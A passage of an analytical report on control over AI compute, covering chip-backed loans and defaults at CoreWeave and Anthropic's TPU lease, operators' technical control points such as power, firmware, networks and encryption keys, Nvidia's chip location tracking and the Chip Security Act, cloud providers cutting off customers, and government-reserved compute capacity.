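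Some leases, like Applied Digital's, also let the landlord veto a transfer to a new tenant. The rating agency KBRA describes the same right at a Michigan campus, apparently the Oracle-backed one that Clifford Chance worked on. However, the tenant there can sublet without consent unless the new occupant is an affiliate of the landlord, so the landlord could block a transfer but not stop another company from moving in. The landlord also has no duty to maintain the finished buildings, so it may have no staff there.

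Blue Owl's position at Hyperion would become much stronger if Meta decided to leave, because its funds could then influence who gets one of the largest powered sites in the United States. But Meta could take its chips with it, and the next tenant would have to bring its own.

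## Who takes over the chips if a borrower or lessee defaults?

Hyperion's lenders have no claim on Meta's chips. A neocloud, however, usually either borrows to buy chips and pledges them to its lenders, or leases them from a company that borrowed to buy them. After a default, the lenders or the lessor may gain the right to decide who uses the chips next.

### A company that exists to borrow

CoreWeave took out three loans against chips in 2026: $8.5 billion in March, $3.1 billion in May and $2.6 billion in August. The lenders pay out the money in stages as the equipment arrives. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for the May loan shows how such a loan divides control.

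The borrower is an SPV three steps below CoreWeave in the corporate structure. It buys the chips and holds the contracts with the two customers that use them. Its lenders have the first claim on its chips, contracts and bank accounts, and on the shares of the SPV itself. The claim on the shares is especially useful because it lets lenders take over the whole company instead of transferring each chip and contract separately. CoreWeave also guarantees the debt.

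The lenders advance 71.42% of the equipment's cost, plus fees. Excluding fees, a fully drawn loan covers $3.1 billion of about $4.3 billion of equipment, and CoreWeave must fund the rest. The equipment could then lose about 29% of its value before it was worth less than the loan.

The lenders pay for most equipment only once it has arrived at or near the data center, the hall has power, and, normally, the SPV holds title. The agreement makes an exception to the title requirement for tax deals in which somebody else, typically a local public body, holds title, but the SPV or its lenders must then have the first claim on the equipment. The nominal owner usually holds title only to save the company tax, and has no say in what the chips do.

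### What lenders control before any default

Customer payments go into a bank account that the lenders can take over if the SPV defaults. The agreement fixes the order in which the SPV spends the money. Rent, power, insurance and other running costs come first, because the chips can't earn money without power. Fees, interest and principal come next, followed by a reserve that covers three months of interest and one month of principal. CoreWeave can take out the remaining cash only if the SPV has met its obligations. If a serious breach gives either side the right to end a customer contract, this cash stays locked in a separate account.

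The loan also comes with covenants, which are promises about how the borrower will behave or perform. One of them compares the SPV's income with its debt payments over three months:

coverage = (customer payments − running costs) ÷ (interest + principal due)

The ratio of the SPV's cash after running costs to the debt payments due must be at least 1.35. If $200 million falls due in a quarter, the SPV needs $270 million after running costs. Falling short can lead to a default even if the SPV has paid every bill, so the lenders can intervene before the money runs out.

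Lenders who hold more than half of the loan can block several business decisions. The SPV generally needs their consent to sell its GPU servers, borrow more than small amounts elsewhere or take on other customers. It also needs consent to cancel or change a customer contract in a way that would seriously harm its finances. Replacing a customer can require consent too, but the lenders have only five business days to object and can't refuse a new customer whose credit is at least as good as the old one's. The lenders have some influence over who uses the chips while the loan is not in default, but they don't choose the computing jobs.

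The people with these votes can change. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) describes the May loan as the first of its kind that investors can trade on a secondary market. The borrower can bar named competitors from buying in, which should stop a rival neocloud from acquiring a majority of the loan and voting on CoreWeave's customers.

### Is the security the hardware or the promise to pay?

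Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* reports that lenders ask whether they are lending against the hardware or the customer contract. The law firm describes a claim on the hardware as perhaps an extra safeguard ("belt and braces") while the market is young.

The May agreement supports that view. Its two financial covenants, the coverage ratio and the cash reserve, don't depend on the market price of the chips. But if a customer contract ends early, the SPV is in default even if all the chips work. For some lesser problems, such as the suspension of a contract, the SPV has 90 days to arrange a comparable replacement.

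Credit ratings also seem to depend on the customer. The $8.5 billion loan relies on computing equipment and one customer contract, and Moody's rated it A3, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). CoreWeave reports that the May loan, which has two contracts, is rated Ba2, five steps lower. The same company arranged both loans and pledged similar equipment, so the difference probably comes mostly from who has promised to pay and on what terms.

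The August loan relies more on the hardware than CoreWeave's earlier loans did. The customer contracts behind the earlier loans lasted until the debt was due. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) contrasts them with the new contracts, which are shorter than the loan's term of about five years. When the new contracts end, CoreWeave can renew them or rent the capacity to someone else, subject to conditions in the loan. The lenders are relying on customers still paying enough to use machines that will be several years old by then.

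That bet is risky because rents can fall quickly. Quinn Emanuel estimated that H100 rental rates fell by roughly 70 to 90% between 2023 and March 2026. If the market price drops to $1 an hour, a customer that agreed to pay $3 an hour for three years still owes $3, but the next customer will pay only $1.

Estimates of how long the chips will be useful vary. CoreWeave spreads their cost over six years, while project lawyers and engineers generally estimate three to four years and some analysts only two to three. After two years, $4.3 billion of equipment would be worth about $2.9 billion if it lost its value evenly over six years, but only about $1.4 billion if it did so over three.

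### From a missed payment to a sale

If CoreWeave's SPV misses a monthly payment on the May loan, CoreWeave, the parent company, has until 30 days after the payment date to put in enough new money to cover it. The lenders can't seize anything over that missed payment in the meantime. This right helps most when CoreWeave itself is financially healthy, because if it is short of cash, the 30 days only delay the default.

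After that, lenders holding a majority of the loan can demand immediate repayment of all of it and tell their agent to enforce the claims. Quinn Emanuel warns that a default on one CoreWeave loan could trigger defaults on all the others. The May agreement's own clause on other debts is narrower, covering only the SPV, its subsidiaries and the holding company directly above it, but a separate trigger tied to CoreWeave's guarantee could extend that coverage.

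Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted with small variations, sets out what a lender can do with pledged equipment after a default. In the quickest remedy, the lender leaves the chips in place and tells the borrower's customers to pay it directly.

The lender can take the chips without going to court if it does so without a breach of the peace. If an employee of the borrower blocks the door, the lender normally has to get a court order. The lender can also disable the machines where they stand, which would let it stop all work on them. It can then sell or lease the chips, privately or at auction, after giving notice. The borrower gets any surplus and still owes any shortfall.

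Every aspect of the sale must be "commercially reasonable". Quinn Emanuel expects borrowers to argue that the lender undervalued the chips, sold them badly or gave up its rights by waiting too long. A lender that loses such a dispute may be unable to collect the full shortfall.

US export controls also limit who can buy the chips. For example, a lender needs a license to sell advanced AI chips to a buyer in China, even in a forced sale. The chips lose value while the lender waits for a license, so the realistic bidders for a large cluster are mostly American companies or buyers in friendly countries.

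The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects data center lenders to respond to defaults as lenders do with ordinary commercial property. In its example, after a default on a $149 million mortgage on Jericho Plaza, the lenders' trustee had a court appoint a receiver, an independent manager who runs the property during the dispute, and moved towards foreclosure. In the AI cases the firm listed in March 2026, investors had sued Oracle and CoreWeave over the companies' disclosures, and none of the cases involved an attempt to repossess chips.

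### Bankruptcy, the landlord and the customer

In the United States, a bankruptcy filing brings an automatic stay, which bars creditors from seizing the bankrupt company's property or collecting its debts without the court's permission. The lender can ask the judge to lift the stay or order payments that make up for the chips' falling value. If $4.3 billion of equipment loses its value evenly over six years, each month of delay costs about $60 million, or about $120 million if it loses its value over three.

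The SPV reduces this risk. If CoreWeave filed for bankruptcy and the SPV didn't, the stay would not normally cover the SPV's chips. The SPV must also have an independent manager approved by the lenders, and companies of this type usually need that manager's vote to file for bankruptcy. A court could still pool the two companies' assets and debts if it decided that they weren't really separate.

Even with a clear right to the chips, the lenders have to get into the building. They ask the landlord to sign a collateral access agreement, which typically lets them enter for a limited time and either keep the equipment there during that time or remove it. They may also want a letter giving them step-in rights to the lease. The May agreement only requires the SPV to try to obtain these documents, usually within 120 days, because CoreWeave can't force a landlord to sign. Without them, the lenders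 may have to negotiate with a landlord who wants the unpaid rent first.

The customer using the machines often has weaker protection than its size would suggest. If a bankrupt cloud provider abandons a service contract, the customer can claim damages but generally can't insist on keeping the machines. A customer that leases the equipment may be able to keep it, because Article 9 protects someone who leases goods in the ordinary course of business from claims by the lessor's lender. To count as a lessee under commercial law, the customer must have received the right to possess the goods, which a lab would struggle to show if its cloud provider keeps the servers. Meeting the accounting test for a lease isn't enough. A cautious lab asks the lenders to promise in advance not to interfere with its use of the machines while it keeps paying.

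### Why lenders would rather find another operator

At Larkfield, a private credit fund has lent $1.95 billion against servers and networking that cost $2.6 billion. Suppose the neocloud collapses, but the lab is still willing to pay $150 million a month. If the fund has the equipment removed and sold for half its original cost, it gets $1.3 billion and loses a third of what it lent. If another neocloud takes over the site, the lab's payments add up to the whole debt in 13 months, before deducting rent, power and the new operator's fee.

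The lenders can't easily run the chips themselves. CoreWeave's SPV relies on a services agreement with its parent, and the lenders are banks and investment funds with no staff to run a cluster. Taking control also carries a legal risk, because in a bankruptcy, Quinn Emanuel notes, other creditors may accuse a lender of having controlled the borrower and ask the court to rank its claim below theirs.

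Clifford Chance advises lenders to check before signing whether they can step into the contracts and replace a party that fails. In practice, lenders who step in choose the next operator, who then takes over the control plane. The lab might notice little change except that a different company bills it.

Replacing the operator helps lenders much less if the lab stops paying. The neocloud may be competent, but the lenders need another customer at the current market price. Using chips as collateral therefore protects lenders well against a bad operator but much less well against a fall in demand for AI, when many customers could fail together and used chips would sell for less.

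### Broadcom's choice if Anthropic stops paying

AI XPV Platform, the SPV that leases TPUs to Anthropic, relies on Broadcom to deal with this second kind of default. Quartz reports that a unit of the investment firm Apollo set up the SPV. The $34.5 billion of debt has three parts, according to Epoch AI:

| Debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
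| A2, senior | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, junior | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for the TPU racks to be sold. The proceeds of a sale go first to the senior lenders, and Broadcom covers whatever they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The junior lenders get only what remains of the proceeds.

Suppose Anthropic defaults when the SPV has drawn all the debt and repaid none. Leave out interest, the costs of the sale and anything recovered from Anthropic. If the racks sell for P billion dollars:

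Broadcom pays = 30 − P, but never more than 29 or less than 0

junior lenders recover = P − 30, but never more than 4.5 or less than 0

| Sale price of the racks | Senior lenders get from the sale | Broadcom pays | Junior lenders recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $29 billion | $0 |
| $17.25 billion (half the debt) | $17.25 billion | $12.75 billion | $0 |
| $30 billion | $30 billion | $0 | $0 |
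| $32.25 billion | $30 billion | $0 | $2.25 billion |
| $34.5 billion | $30 billion | $0 | $4.5 billion |

If the racks sell at half price, the senior lenders lose nothing, Broadcom pays $12.75 billion and the junior lenders lose everything. The junior lenders recover money only if the price exceeds $30 billion, or 87% of the total debt. If the racks were initially worth $34.5 billion and lost value evenly over six years, they would fall below that threshold after about nine months. Anthropic's lease payments lower the threshold by reducing the senior debt, which has to be repaid first.

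Quartz describes Broadcom's obligation as covering the full senior balance and doesn't mention a cap. In this example, the cap matters only if the racks sell for less than $1 billion, in which case the senior lenders could lose up to $1 billion.

The example is close to a worst case because the SPV draws the money in about 16 stages. It expects to have drawn around $24 billion by summer 2027. If it had drawn each part in proportion and repaid nothing by then, a sale for half the outstanding debt would cost Broadcom about $8.9 billion. Broadcom's exposure grows as more racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays.

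The TPUs might not sell for even half price. Anthropic is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, and more than a gigawatt of TPUs would then reach the market at once. Far fewer companies have software ready for TPUs than for Nvidia's GPUs. Google is the obvious buyer, and it would know that Broadcom had to make up any shortfall in the price.

Broadcom might therefore prefer to take over the lease. It would pay the rent and gain the right to use the racks, which it could pass on to Google or to another lab. This would be better for the junior lenders, because rent at the old level would also keep paying their interest and principal. But Broadcom has no duty to consider them and will presumably choose whichever option costs it less.

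Broadcom would also need somewhere to run the racks. If Fluidstack failed as well, Google could take over the leases on some of the buildings. Broadcom would then control the chips in buildings that Google controlled.

If Anthropic were bankrupt, the stay would delay both options. Anthropic could keep the lease by making up the missed payments and showing that it could make future ones, or it could reject the lease and return the racks. The SPV's position as nominal owner might also be challenged. US commercial law treats a lease as a disguised loan if the lessee can't cancel it and it lasts for the rest of the equipment's useful life. Anthropic's lease runs for five years, which is longer than some estimates of a GPU's useful life. If a court applied the same reasoning to these TPUs, Anthropic would count as their owner and the SPV as a lender with a claim on them.

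Broadcom may give the same kind of support again. Broadcom (2026) presents Anthropic's racks as the start of a platform for more than 20 GW of computing capacity through 2028, with OpenAI among the intended users. If Broadcom supported up to $30 billion of debt per gigawatt, backing the whole platform could commit it to about $600 billion. If a slump made several labs default together, Broadcom could have to honor many of those promises at once, when the chips were worth least.

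### When the lessor's founder is on the lessee's board

SpaceX leases some of its AI chips from funds run by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. On paper, Valor is in a position like AI XPV Platform's, because it owns the chips and could ask for them back if SpaceX stopped paying.

Gracias would have duties to both sides in a default. Valor's investors would want the rent or the chips, while SpaceX's shareholders would want more time. He could step aside from the decision at one company or both, but Valor might still be slower to repossess than a lessor with no ties to SpaceX. Any lenders with a claim on Valor's chips would have less reason to wait.

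Anthropic rents machines from SpaceX. If Valor owns any of them, a SpaceX default could leave Anthropic with less capacity, even if Anthropic had paid its own bills on time.

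## Who can technically stop, redirect or inspect the work?

US law lets a lender disable a defaulting borrower's chips without removing them, but the lender usually cannot log in to them. It needs help from someone who can reach the machines in person or over a network. At Larkfield, that means the staff of the neocloud or the landlord. The chip maker also has some technical power, though much less than people often assume.

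### From the breaker to the encryption key

Whoever controls the breakers inside a data center can stop a hall of machines immediately. If the site has batteries and generators, a power cut by the utility takes longer to stop the machines. Control over cooling is almost as powerful. Cruzes puts the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack. AI clusters now commonly exceed that, so they depend on pumped liquid. If the pumps fail, the chips slow down and then shut down, usually within minutes. Control over power and cooling doesn't let anyone read or copy the work, although a power meter gives a rough idea of how busy the machines are.

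A person with physical access can unplug a rack in minutes, but removing a cluster of Larkfield's size would take weeks. Stolen drives are of little use without the keys that decrypt them.

Each server also contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that stays on when the main machine is off. Operators use it to remotely restart the server, cut its power or install a new operating system. They can send the same command to thousands of servers within seconds, but erasing, testing and preparing the machines for another customer takes hours or days.

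Firmware is the low-level code that starts a chip and manages its hardware. Modern AI chips accept only firmware that carries the maker's digital signature, so the maker decides which versions can run. Firmware signing is a slow form of control because the operator normally decides when to install them. A new version may take days or weeks to spread, and if the maker refused to issue any more, it might not matter for months.

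Whoever runs the network can isolate a cluster in seconds. They can also see how much data goes where, and can read or copy any of it that travels unencrypted. Copying a model can be very quick. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would cross a link of 100 gigabits per second in

(10¹² bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 80 seconds

Labs that worry about theft therefore have good reason to limit how fast data can leave a site.

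An operator can use the control plane to cancel a job in seconds and assign the machines to a different user soon afterwards. The control plane shows which accounts are running which jobs, but not necessarily what the jobs contain. An administrator inside the lab's own environment can often read decrypted weights and copy them immediately. An administrator of the cloud service can lock out a single person without affecting other users.

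Anyone with an encryption key and a copy of the data it protects can read that data. Withdrawing the key makes stored weights unreadable, but a job that has already loaded them may keep running until it restarts.

### Who normally holds each point

"Customer" in this table means the company whose model is running, such as Larkfield's lab. Individual contracts differ, especially over cooling and the network.

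| Point of control | Self-owned | Powered shell, tenant's own chips | Whole machines rented from a neocloud | Managed cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | Owner, utility | Landlord, tenant, utility | Neocloud or its landlord, utility | Cloud company or its landlord, utility |
| Physical access | Owner | Tenant, with some access for the landlord | Neocloud, often with the landlord's staff | Cloud company, sometimes with a landlord's staff |
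| Server management controllers | Owner | Tenant | Neocloud | Cloud company |
| Firmware signing | Chip and server makers | Chip and server makers | Chip and server makers | Chip and server makers |
| Network | Owner | Tenant | Neocloud; customer within its own environment | Cloud company; customer sets some rules |
| Control plane | Owner | Tenant | Neocloud assigns machines; customer often schedules jobs | Cloud company |
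| Administrator accounts | Owner | Tenant | Customer on the machines; neocloud for the service around them | Customer for its own account; cloud company for everything beneath it |
| Keys for weights and data | Owner | Tenant | Customer, if it keeps them off the neocloud's systems | Cloud company by default; customer if it chooses |

In cloud regions isolated for government use, cleared staff may hold the powers in the last column. Google comes closest to holding all the powers in a column on its own, because it both designs and runs its TPUs. A lab that leases TPUs for use elsewhere presumably depends on Google or Broadcom for firmware, even if it runs the machines itself.

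Customers with less control don't necessarily pay less. Bajarin explains that the price of managed compute has to cover the hardware and the risk that it sits idle or loses value faster than expected, plus an extra profit margin. Hyperscalers accept that price when getting machines now is worth more to them than waiting.

### Why stopping a cluster is easier than taking over its work

A large training run uses thousands of chips that work in step and constantly exchange results, so a failure in one part can halt the whole run. Larkfield's neocloud could therefore stop the lab's training by cutting off a small part of the cluster, without needing to understand the model or know what the lab was training it to do.

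The lab protects itself by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model and the state of its training. If it saves one every half hour, a sudden stop destroys 15 minutes of work on average. At Larkfield's rent of $150 million a month, that work costs about $50,000. Finding another 100 MW of machines is a much bigger problem. The lab also needs to store a checkpoint somewhere else, because otherwise the neocloud would hold the model as well as the computers.

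To continue the training run for its own benefit, the neocloud would need the decrypted checkpoint, the training code, the data, and engineers who could fix the run when something broke. Erasing the servers and renting them to somebody else is far simpler. Similarly, SpaceX can take back its machines from Anthropic because it possesses Colossus 1, but it would have neither the right to use Claude nor an easy way to run it.

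Serving a finished model requires less than training one, and someone with a usable copy of the weights can do it on other hardware with much less help from the model's developers. A lab that rents machines therefore faces a greater threat from someone copying its weights than from someone hijacking a training run.

### What can an operator see?

Encrypting data on a disk or a network link is routine, but ordinary chips must decrypt it before computing with it. An operator with enough control over a server may then be able to read the model weights in its memory. Contracts such as CoreWeave's with OpenAI forbid this, and confidential computing adds a technical barrier. The processor isolates the customer's part of the memory from the operator's software, and encryption protects data moving between the main processor and the GPU.

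Nvidia brought this to its data center GPUs with the H100. A customer would typically use it in four steps:

1. The server starts in its protected mode.
2. The processor and GPU each produce a signed report of their own state, called a remote attestation.
3. The customer's key service checks the reports against the versions it has approved.
4. If they match, the service releases the key, and the machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

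If the operator replaces the approved software, the report changes and the key service does not release the key. The operator can still turn the machines off and see when they are busy, how much power they draw and roughly how much data they send. Protection is weaker against someone with prolonged physical access to the hardware, and the customer has to trust the chip maker, whose certificates are used to verify the reports.

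Confidential computing was easier to use for serving models on a few chips than for training on thousands, where the connections between chips need protection too. Nvidia's Blackwell generation extended encryption to the links between GPUs. A lab shouldn't assume that a rented cluster uses these protections unless the contract requires them and the lab checks the attestation reports.

Who holds the encryption keys affects who can read the data, even without confidential computing. By default, a cloud provider creates and stores the keys for its customers' data. A customer can control a key inside the provider's key service, which lets it set permissions and withdraw access, though the provider still runs the service. The strictest option is to keep the key on equipment outside the cloud, so the provider must request each use. A provider that receives a court order for stored data could then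 hand over only an unreadable copy. But a fault in the customer's own key server can stop the customer's work, just as a fault at the provider can.

### What power does the chip maker keep?

Nvidia sells its chips outright, but buyers still depend on it for firmware, drivers, security fixes and spare parts. It could pressure an operator by withholding these, although chips that already work would normally keep working. Its control over future supply probably gives it more leverage, since a neocloud that can't get the next generation of chips will struggle to compete.

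Nvidia may also be gaining control over buildings. The miner Hut 8 has leased 704 MW at its Beacon Point site to an unnamed tenant, which the *Financial Times* identified as Nvidia. Neither company has confirmed this. Bajarin adds that Nvidia may sublet the capacity to neoclouds, in which case it would be both their chip supplier and their landlord.

Nvidia can observe some chips after the sale through its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program on each server to report temperature, power, errors and use. Nvidia describes the program as read-only and has published its source code, so customers can check what it collects. In an earlier announcement, Nvidia said the software was optional and could not change how a GPU operates.

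The service also performs attestation, in which the GPU measures its firmware and configuration and signs the result with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with reference values created alongside each firmware version, then returns a pass or a fail. Customers can run the check daily or on demand. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with the firmware, but not who is using the chip or what they are training.

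Nvidia supplies both the certificate and the reference values, so it decides what counts as a genuine chip in a good state. The check also gives tenants some power, because Nvidia offers the service to cloud customers as well as owners, and a lab can use it to test machines it doesn't own. Fleet Intelligence can monitor older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, but its attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin.

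### How a location check works

Fleet Intelligence can also estimate where a chip is. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses data from the server and the delay in its communications. The delay is informative because a signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, then

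maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 km away. The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, since the chip could be far away or the network could be busy. The reply must also carry the chip's own signature, because otherwise it would show only that some computer was nearby.

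The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory checks, estimates that this method is accurate to about 50 miles. That distance corresponds to a delay of 0.8 milliseconds, so good results need timing servers fairly close to the data centers. The group argues that a software update would be enough and that the chip's owner would control the software. Google's parent company, Alphabet, already uses something similar to track its TPUs across its own data centers, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

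On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence so they can verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covers a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners. Nvidia can impose such conditions through its sales and partner agreements, without any special control mechanism in the chip.

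The service covered just over 100,000 GPUs when Nvidia made the announcement, about half as many as Colossus 1 contains. Even if all were GB200s, they would amount to around 250,000 H100e, or little more than 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Nvidia also inspects some customers' sites after delivery and says it will continue.

### Tracking chips or switching them off

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips, initially wanted to do more than track chips. He told Reuters that he planned a bill to keep chips from starting up without a proper export license. Whoever controlled those licenses would have had a way to stop computers they neither owned nor operated.

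In 2025, China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of having already built such a "kill switch", along with tracking features, into its chips. heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reports that the accusation centered on the H20, a chip modified for China. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that its GPUs have any such features. It argues that an attacker who gained control of a built-in switch could disable every system that uses the chips, including hospital scanners and air traffic radar. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

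No public evidence contradicts Nvidia's denial, though outsiders can't fully verify it and Nvidia had sales in China to protect. Nvidia's security argument is strong against a compulsory remote switch but much weaker against location checks, which report on a chip but can't disable it. Nvidia accepts software that customers knowingly install, but the new rule for foreign neoclouds makes installing it much less voluntary.

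The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, keeps the location tracking without the remote off switch. As drafted, it would require the US government to verify the location of advanced chips shipped abroad through site inspections, assurances from companies or signals from the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill should be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would restrict where a chip can work. The bill would therefore give the US government more power to inspect foreign data centers but no new way to stop them remotely.

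The chip industry's trade association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia is a member, but Foster says its representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. Nvidia's announcement two and a half weeks later makes the association's objection hard to sustain, at least for recent chips in cooperative data centers. Tracking smuggled chips is harder because smugglers have no reason to install the software, though if a chip stopped reporting, an inspector would at least know where to look.

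The act is not yet law. A House committee approved it 42-0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025), and supporters now want to pass it as part of the annual defense bill. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip measures for that bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach the act and two other bills. Both chambers still have to pass the package and the president has to sign it, so its wording could change.

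A location check also can't detect remote use. A chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company rented it over the internet. An inspector would need the cloud company's customer records to find that out.

### When Microsoft and Amazon cut customers off

In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns about 49%. The European Union had just imposed sanctions on Nayara. Its staff lost their Outlook email and Teams accounts, and the company complained that it couldn't reach its own data even though it had paid for its licenses. Nayara argued that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension. It moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff, and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them, and Nayara withdrew the case.

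Nayara's refinery kept operating because Microsoft controlled its office software rather than its plant. A company whose main product runs in the cloud would have fewer ways to work around a cutoff.

In August 2025, *The Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit in the Israeli defense ministry, used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. In September, Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, saying its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's other Israeli contracts, including those for cybersecurity, continued.

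Microsoft said it made this decision without looking at the customer's content. It relied on its own business records, which showed how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and which AI services it bought. Encryption would not have hidden that information, because a provider needs it to bill the customer. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data out within days of the August article. The delay between the article and the cut-off therefore probably mattered more to the unit than any right of appeal.

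Amazon gave the social network Parler much less time. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler it would suspend its account in about a day for failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. AWS kept the data so Parler could move it elsewhere. Parler sued, but a federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service. The site was largely offline for about five weeks until it found other hosting.

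A provider can also cut off one person. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself.

None of these customers was an AI lab, and email is much easier to replace than a training cluster. Parler and Nayara both went to court, but Parler lost its request for an immediate order and Nayara's case ended without a ruling. The Israeli unit avoided the worst disruption because it could move its data before the provider acted. A lab could do the same with its checkpoints, but it would still need somewhere to run them.

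## How much compute is reserved for defense and intelligence, and on whose terms?

The Israeli unit that lost its Microsoft services had kept its data in a commercial cloud. The US government buys from the same few companies, but it puts its secret work in isolated data centers and sets many of the rules there. Governments reserve compute in four main ways:

| Kind of claim | Who holds title | Who employs the operators | Who authorizes operation | Who may use idle capacity |
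|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned machine | The government | Often a contractor that runs the laboratory | The agency that owns it | Other users the agency approves |
| Classified cloud region | The cloud company | The cloud company | Defense or intelligence security officials | Other approved government customers and contractors |
| Framework contract | The cloud company | The cloud company | The same officials, service by service | The company's other customers in that region |
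| Private data center on federal land | The developer or its tenants; the government keeps the land | The developer or its tenants | The agency, as landlord; security officials for any military portion | The developer and its customers |

Authorizing a system means deciding that it is secure enough for a given kind of data. In the first three rows, operators who handle secret data also need a clearance, which the government grants after investigating them. On federal land, only operators in a military portion would normally need a clearance.

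### Machines the government owns

El Capitan is a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of US nuclear weapons, owns it, but employees of the contractor that manages the laboratory run it. The three US weapons laboratories share it. Its 44,544 AMD chips are each about as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so it has about 44,000 H100e, or 0.2% of the world's 20 million at the end of 2025. This share understates its value to the weapons program, because simulations of nuclear explosions need 64-bit arithmetic, and El Capitan opened as the fastest computer in the world on the standard 64-bit test.

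The Department of Energy, NNSA's parent, announced bigger AI machines in October 2025. Nvidia and Oracle agreed to build Solstice, with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, and Equinox, with 10,000, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. If Solstice's chips match the GB200, it will have 253,000 H100e, nearly six times as many as El Capitan. AMD agreed to supply two more machines, Lux and Discovery, to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee through a $1 billion partnership.

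The government has less control over the Oak Ridge pair than over El Capitan. A department official told Reuters that the department would host the computers, the companies would provide the machines and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power. The four machines are planned for science and energy research as well as national security, so most of their capacity may never be used for defense.

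### Clouds cut off from the internet

A classified cloud region is a group of data centers that a company owns but keeps off the public internet. Amazon opened its first region for top-secret data in 2014 and its first for secret data in 2017. It has since added a second region of each kind. Microsoft launched a top-secret cloud in 2021 alongside its secret one. Oracle won approval to host top-secret work in 2023, and Google in 2024. None of the four publishes how many chips these clouds contain.

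Commercial clouds for classified work are gaining customers and suppliers. In June 2026 the NNSA, which owns El Capitan, set up a cloud with Amazon for secret nuclear weapons data, so it now also relies on a commercial provider (NNSA, 2026). A month later the neocloud CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos announced an AI cloud for US spies and soldiers, inside data centers accredited for intelligence work (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). MeriTalk quotes an Amazon executive who said that defense contractors can also have their own tenancy, or separate share, within the company's secret region.

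This only slightly widens the group that can use idle machines. Amazon can't rent its secret region's idle machines to an AI lab on a quiet weekend, because the region has no connection to the commercial cloud.

Google also sells a version of its cloud that runs on the customer's premises without any connection to Google. NATO's communications agency signed up for it in November 2025, for a training and analysis center in Poland. NATO will have physical custody of the machines, unlike customers of Amazon's regions, but will still need Google for new software and security fixes. The announcement didn't disclose the system's size.

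### Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts

In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 GW of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers. It planned to start construction in 2026. The capacity would serve its top-secret and secret regions and GovCloud, which handles unclassified government work, but Amazon didn't say how much each would get. Epoch AI estimates a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of critical IT load (the power used by computing equipment), so 1.3 GW would cost about $49 billion. That is close to Amazon's budget, which suggests that the 1.3 GW is critical IT load and that the budget includes the servers.

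This appears to be the largest capacity that any company has publicly set aside for a government. If Amazon filled it with Nvidia's GB200, the total would be

1,300 MW × 1,210 H100e per MW ≈ 1.57 million H100e

or 8% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. But none of it existed then, and the stock has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring the world to about 218 million H100e. Suppose that Amazon finishes everything by the end of 2027 and installs chips as dense as those Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028, at 2,290 H100e per megawatt. The government capacity would then be about 3 million H100e, or 1.4% of the total. If half of it were classified, the secret part would be 0.7%.

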